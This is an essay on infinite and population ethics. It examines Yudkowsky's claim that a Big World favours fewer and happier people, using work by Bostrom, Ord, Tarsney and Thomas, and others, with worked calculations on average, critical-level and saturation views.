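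Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this kind of problem "infinitarian paralysis". In ordinary arithmetic with infinite quantities, adding a finite amount to an infinite one leaves it the same, so we can't change the total amount of happiness or suffering, or the average. Taken literally, total and average utilitarianism therefore imply that it makes no difference whether we cause a genocide or prevent one, and Bostrom thinks a theory that implies this has failed.

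One remedy is to count only what we can affect. A commenter told Yudkowsky that "alarm bells should go off" when he gave moral weight to people with no causal connection to us. Relativity limits our influence to places that light from here can reach, which probably contain a finite number of people.

Bostrom doesn't think this works. It would require us to do good even when, by the theory's own standard, the world as a whole would be no better. It also depends on physics that could be wrong. If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that we can affect infinitely many people by at least some fixed amount, the expected value of our actions is undefined. Deciding to ignore anyone beyond the reach of light would be wrong if we could affect them after all. Even without faster-than-light influence, our actions might have infinitely many effects in a universe that goes through endless cycles.

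Yudkowsky has another reason to count people elsewhere. If they don't count, he can't appeal to their existence when he argues that a child we decide not to have will be born anyway.

### Merging identical regions

The problem wouldn't arise if identical Hubble volumes counted as one, as Yudkowsky hoped. He took the idea from quantum mechanics. When particles can reach the same arrangement by two routes, the theory adds the contributions of both routes and counts the arrangement once. If identical Hubble volumes combine in the same way, infinite space reduces to a finite whole, about the size of all the quantum branches together.

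A commenter doubted the physics, arguing that quantum mechanics combines contributions to a state of the whole universe, and that two distant regions are separate parts of one such state. Detecting interference between them would require an event with both regions in its past.

Even if the regions do merge, they have to keep different weights. If each arrangement counted once, the happy and unhappy versions of every life would both be counted whatever anyone did, and steven's objection would apply again.

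The weights that steven proposed don't require any merging, but they can still give an infinite total, even though the usual rules for programs ensure that the weights add up to no more than one. *On infinite ethics* points out that welfare can grow as fast as the weights shrink. Suppose that people with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a welfare of 2, 4 and 8, and so on without end. Each contributes 1, so the total is infinite. Making everyone a million times better off wouldn't change it. A limit on how good a life can be would prevent this, and that may be a reasonable assumption for human lives.

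### Infinite totals that can change

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes changing the arithmetic by using hyperreal numbers. These include many different infinite numbers, as well as infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each hyperreal corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and Ord uses the running totals of welfare as the sequence. If everyone in an endless row has a welfare of one, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the result ω. If one person gains seven units, the totals are seven higher from that person onwards, and the value is ω + 7. A universe in which 99 per cent of the people on each planet are happy comes out infinitely better than one in which 99 per cent are miserable, even though we could pair the happy people in the two universes one to one.

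A commenter in 2008 had the same intuition and said that anyone who lived forever would rather suffer one day a year and be happy the rest than the reverse, although both lives would contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering.

Ord's method can also measure changes in average welfare. Suppose the average is 9.98, as in Yudkowsky's example with the babies, and the population is P, an infinite hyperreal number. Making an existing person better off by 10 raises the average by 10/P, while creating a person with a welfare of 10 raises it by about 0.02/P. Both changes are infinitesimal, but the first is about 500 times the second, so an average utilitarian can still prefer to help people who already exist.

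The order in which people are counted still matters, because rearranging infinitely many of them can change the value of a world. Ord also has to start counting from some point, although space has no special centre. He says the theory needs much more development before it could apply to a physically realistic universe. Bostrom examined a similar method in 2011, partly at Ord's suggestion, and objected that some comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. Ord leaves those comparisons undecided. The effect of a change to one person's welfare usually doesn't depend on that mathematical choice.

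*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) explains why no theory can completely ignore the order of people and also count every improvement. Suppose that everyone at an even-numbered place in an endless row is happy and everyone else is unhappy. If the person at place 2 becomes unhappy too, the world is worse for that person and better for nobody. But infinitely many people are still happy and infinitely many are unhappy, so we could rearrange the original row to get the same pattern. If order makes no difference, the two worlds are equally good, and the theory doesn't count the person's loss.

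Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, avoid infinite totals by adding up only the differences between two outcomes. If one person loses a unit of welfare, two people gain one each, and infinitely many others are unaffected, the result is better by one unit. Almost every proposal for extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds agrees with this rule. When we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if nothing else existed. Tarsney and Wilkinson concede that the small chance of having infinite effects is a serious unsolved problem.

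Their rule answers steven, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky. It treats not existing as having a welfare of zero, so creating a person with a welfare of 10 is as good as raising an existing person's welfare by 10. Copies elsewhere are the same in both outcomes, so they cancel out. To keep his conclusion, Yudkowsky needs something like Ord's averages, in which what we should do still depends on people we can't affect.

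Perfect impartiality may not be possible. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. That would leave room for Yudkowsky's view that people in our own region have a special claim on us, but it doesn't show that they are the people we should favour.

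## Whether a large universe favours fewer and happier people

Hanson suspected that physics had little to do with Yudkowsky's conclusion. In the comments on *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be expressing the usual intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, that once far more people exist than live on Earth now, adding more can't matter much compared with how well each of them lives. Someone could have that intuition without believing in distant copies.

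Yudkowsky answered that he values new people for their diversity. The first people added to a population bring new kinds of experience, but later ones increasingly repeat existing kinds, so creating the best lives becomes more important than creating new ones. The size of the universe matters to this argument because a Big World already contains every kind of person.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine that he had just glimpsed a speck of dust. Someone with a thousand units of resources could simulate a thousand Hansons, each seeing the speck at a different point in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, or could make the one Hanson a thousand times richer. Nearly everyone would choose the richer Hanson, but the example is a little unfair because the thousand Hansons are almost identical. A thousand strangers with good lives would be harder to turn down.

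Yudkowsky also gives the example of mathematicians. If Earth were the only inhabited planet, they should share every result, because a theorem that nobody here proved would never be known. If there are a vast number of Earths, they can avoid spoilers and enjoy discovering the best theorems for themselves.

He applied this to a future in which humanity spreads across galaxies. That future could have either about 10^30 people or about 10^15 people with 10^15 times the standard of living, "or however that scales". He thought the smaller population was acceptable because quantum branching already supplies nearly all the diversity there is.

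Some commenters doubted that diversity elsewhere could replace diversity here. One pointed out that an interesting person nearby can enrich our lives in a way that a copy in a distant galaxy never will. Another asked whether "weird people" would become much more important if we discovered that the universe was small. Yudkowsky's view implies that they would, because nobody elsewhere would be living lives like theirs.

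### Circular preferences and familiar numbers

A commenter warned that people's preferences about population are often incoherent. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, and we can repeatedly double the population by lowering everyone's welfare by 1 per cent. Each exchange looks attractive, but after about 460 of them, welfare has fallen to 1. Anyone who accepts every exchange but still prefers the original world to the final one has circular preferences.

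Yudkowsky didn't think his view had this problem and asked to be shown a reversal if he had missed one. A later commenter insisted that the view did lead to circular preferences, but didn't explain how. Average utilitarianism can't lead to circular preferences because it ranks all worlds by a single number, and an average utilitarian would refuse the first exchange.

Hanson suspected instead that people are biased towards whatever they are used to. Most people see a world with 1 per cent of our population or standard of living as a terrible loss, but one with 100 times as much as a small gain. Yudkowsky replied that he would consistently like 100 times as much diversity, and that population as such didn't concern him. Another commenter suggested that a small, very happy population may seem inadequate only because we live among billions.

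### Yudkowsky's later statements

In April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he tended towards average utilitarianism "in a Big and possibly Infinite World". In a later comment, he wrote that we can't create anyone in a Big World and can only decide how to allocate measure among experiences. He said the size of reality had satisfied his desire for novelty, which made him an average utilitarian. He accepted that adding experiences below the average for the whole universe is bad. But if Earth and its descendants had the only minds anywhere, he would welcome the creation of new experiences and accept the Repugnant Conclusion "without a qualm".

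He thought the phrase "lives barely worth living" misled people, because it suggests someone just short of suicide. He preferred "lives barely worth celebrating", meaning lives we would be slightly glad to hear about. In 2008 he had attributed the repugnance to scope insensitivity, our failure to feel that a thousand small celebrations are worth a thousand times as much as one.

On what philosophers call a variable value view, the number of people matters in a small universe and their average welfare matters in a large one. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define a simple version that multiplies average welfare by a function of population size. The function rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling, as N/(N + 10 billion) does, where N is the number of people. Doubling the population from one billion raises this example function by 83 per cent, but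 doubling it from 10^15 raises it by only 0.0005 per cent.

A view like this doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion even in a small universe. By the example formula, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have a value of 50, while any number of people with a welfare of 1 have a value of at most 1. Yudkowsky's acceptance of the conclusion therefore needs a limit. In 2008 he said he had pictured few enough people for each to have reasonably unique experiences. If the population grew until new people merely repeated old experiences, he would have a qualm because of his own argument from diversity.

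### What a large background does to the average

Tarsney and Thomas use "background population" to mean everyone whose existence and welfare our choice doesn't affect. They prove that in a finite world with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks our options in the same way as a critical-level view, on which adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level. That level is the average welfare of the background population. They prove the same for variable value views.

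The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the background contains N people with an average welfare of c, and we add n people with a welfare of w. The average changes by

n(w − c) / (N + n).

If N is much larger than n, this is almost exactly n(w − c)/N. Since N is the same whatever we choose, we can compare options by n(w − c) alone, which is the value of the new people on a critical-level view.

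Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the stakes with ten billion existing people who have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian will always raise the existing people, because that brings the average to 2, and no number of new people can bring it above 1.5. With a vast background, the answer depends on c:

| Background average, c | Value of raising 10 billion people from 1 to 2 | Value of creating 100 billion people at 1.5 | Number of new people needed for creation to win |
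|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 150 billion | more than 6.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 billion | 50 billion | more than 20 billion |
| 1.6 | 10 billion | −10 billion | no number is enough |

Creating people can be the better choice even without an astronomically large background. If c is 1 and we can create 100 billion people, a background of just over 15 billion is enough.

We therefore don't need a Big World to reach this result. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth died each year for 66 million years. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Counting only mammals, and weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, still gives a background equivalent to about 10^13 humans.

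The average welfare of the background is much harder to estimate. If the background consists mainly of small animals, most of which die young, c is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, c could be almost anything. A Big World doesn't by itself favour fewer and happier people, because c could be low in a universe of any size.

Shulman, who objected to Yudkowsky's argument in 2008, had already sketched an argument very similar to Tarsney and Thomas's in a 2014 blog post. They discovered the post while revising their paper.

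### How many people to create

Suppose that we have 2,000 units of resources to divide equally among as many people as we like, and that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share. Someone with one unit has a welfare of zero, and each doubling adds about 0.7. If everyone gets r units, there are 2,000/r people, and a critical-level view gives them a value of

(2,000/r) × (ln r − c).

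This is greatest when ln r = 1 + c, so the best share is e^(1+c) and the best welfare is always one unit above the background average.

| Background average, c | Best share | Welfare of each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.37 | −1 | 5,437 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 736 |
| 2 | 20.1 | 3 | 100 |

The row for zero is also what total utilitarianism recommends. If the rest of the universe has an average welfare of 2, an average utilitarian will create about 7.4 times fewer people than a total utilitarian would and give each of them three times the welfare. So this part of Yudkowsky's conclusion holds if the rest of the universe is happy.

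Whether it supports his choice between 10^15 and 10^30 people depends on how welfare scales with resources. If 10^15 times the standard of living means 10^15 times the welfare, the totals are equal, and any positive c favours the smaller population. If welfare grows with the natural logarithm of resources, 10^15 times the resources adds only about 35 units to each life. The larger population is then far better if its members are one unit above the background average, and far worse if they are one unit below.

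The argument gives people who are already alive no general priority over new people whose welfare is above average. In the earlier example, helping one existing person did as much good as creating 500 happy people, but even then a civilisation able to create trillions of happy people should make great sacrifices to do so. Yudkowsky was unsure whether moral civilisations should create lots of happy people, but an average utilitarian should say yes whenever the new people would be happier than the background population.

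Tarsney and Thomas work out what this means for preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They imagine that ten billion people with a welfare of 1 are alive now, that 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will live later if we avoid catastrophe, and that catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. The background population has an average welfare of zero. By their figures, if there is no background population, reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is worth only 0.00000002 units of each living person's welfare. With a background population of 10^20, it is worth about 0.2 units, a fifth of what each of them has.

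### When the rest of the universe is miserable

In the row for −2, the best policy is to create 5,437 people whose lives aren't worth living. This kind of result is the standard objection to judging an unhappy universe by its average. By that standard, creating miserable people can even be better than creating happy ones. If c is −100, creating 1,000 people at −90 has a value of 10,000, while creating ten people at +100 has a value of 2,000.

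A happy background creates a different problem. If c is 10, creating 1,000 people with a welfare of 9 has a value of −1,000, and creating one person at −900 has a value of −910, so an average utilitarian must prefer to create the one person in agony. Many people favour averaging because they want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but something very similar returns when c is zero, because enough lives barely above zero are then better to add than any given number of excellent ones. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the ones that averaging was supposed to avoid.

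They also describe how others could exploit average utilitarians. Suppose that everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian and wants us to create more people. The Andromedans could create enormous numbers of tiny animals with bland lives and send us the evidence, which would bring the background average close to zero. If the average had been 2 before, we would respond by creating 736 people instead of 100.

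An average utilitarian might try to avoid this by averaging only over people in the part of the future we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can make two people with the same values work against each other. Anna must create either one person now with welfare 0 or one person later with welfare −1. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, that life is in the past when Ben chooses, so he ignores it and creates the one person at 6. Anna's average is then 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life, so he creates three people at 5, and her average is 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1, although both she and Ben would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

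### Discounting people who resemble others

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on joint work with Tarsney, makes precise the idea that similar lives add less and less value. It represents every possible kind of experience as a point on a map. Each experience lights up its own point and the area around it in proportion to its welfare. The brighter an area already is, the less extra light adds to its brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus that of its bad ones.

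In the draft's simplified model, the map is a grid of nine squares, and a square that receives x units of light has a brightness of x/(x + 1). A good experience lights its own square and the adjoining ones, so endless copies of one experience light at most six squares and have a value below 6. A world with every kind of experience can approach a value of 9.

This theory supports Yudkowsky's claim that extra people matter less in a Big World, but it doesn't support putting existing people first. Raising someone's welfare by 10 adds as much light as creating a similar person with a welfare of 10. If the area is already saturated, both are nearly worthless. Forethought acknowledges that an infinite universe may already be saturated everywhere. It suggests using infinitesimal numbers so that improvements still count, but helping the existing person and creating the new one would still count equally.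 Yudkowsky needs averages as well as diversity to explain why a Big World reduces the value of creating people but not the value of helping them.

The theory also has what Forethought calls a "cheap suffering" problem. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, more torture hardly matters in a universe that already contains enough similar torture. Applying saturation only to good experiences would avoid this, but then enough very slightly bad lives could outweigh any amount of bliss.

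*The Reified Referent*, a critique of the theory, questions whether diversity has value of its own. Novelty and surprise feel good, but a person's welfare already includes their value, so we shouldn't count it twice. The critique also quotes Elliott Thornley's objection that nobody benefits from the extra variety. If this is right, Yudkowsky loses his explanation of why creating people matters more in a small universe. His preference for a high average would need another basis, such as his wish for a larger share of happy future selves.

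### If the universe might be small

In 2008 a commenter proposed a wager in which we assume that only finitely many copies of us exist, even if the chance of this is minuscule, because otherwise we have nothing to gain or lose.

An average utilitarian can face a similar wager without any infinities. Suppose they think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the universe contains only 10^20 people, and that otherwise it contains 10^40. Improving people's lives by one unit in total raises the average by 10^−20 in the small universe and by 10^−40 in the large one. Weighted by probability, the gain in the small universe is still about 10^14 times as large. An average utilitarian who is almost certain that the universe is enormous should therefore act as if it were small. If Yudkowsky is right about diversity, creating new people also matters most in a small universe.

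Tarsney has argued elsewhere that this reasoning leads average utilitarians to selfishness. In the smallest possible universe, you are the only mind, and giving yourself one unit of welfare raises the average by one. In a universe of 10^20 people, giving one unit each to a billion others raises the average by 10^−11. An average utilitarian should therefore help themselves instead of the billion others if they think there is more than about a one-in-100-billion chance that nobody else exists.

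These results come from calculating the average welfare in each possible universe and weighting it by that universe's probability. Tarsney and Thomas treat this as the natural default, but they mention an alternative that divides the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. The alternative reverses the wager. Even if the universe with 10^40 people has only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it adds 10^34 to the expected number of people, far more than the 10^20 in the small one. Its average welfare would then set the critical level, so Yudkowsky would have to compare every new life with the average in a Big World even if he were almost certain that the universe was small.
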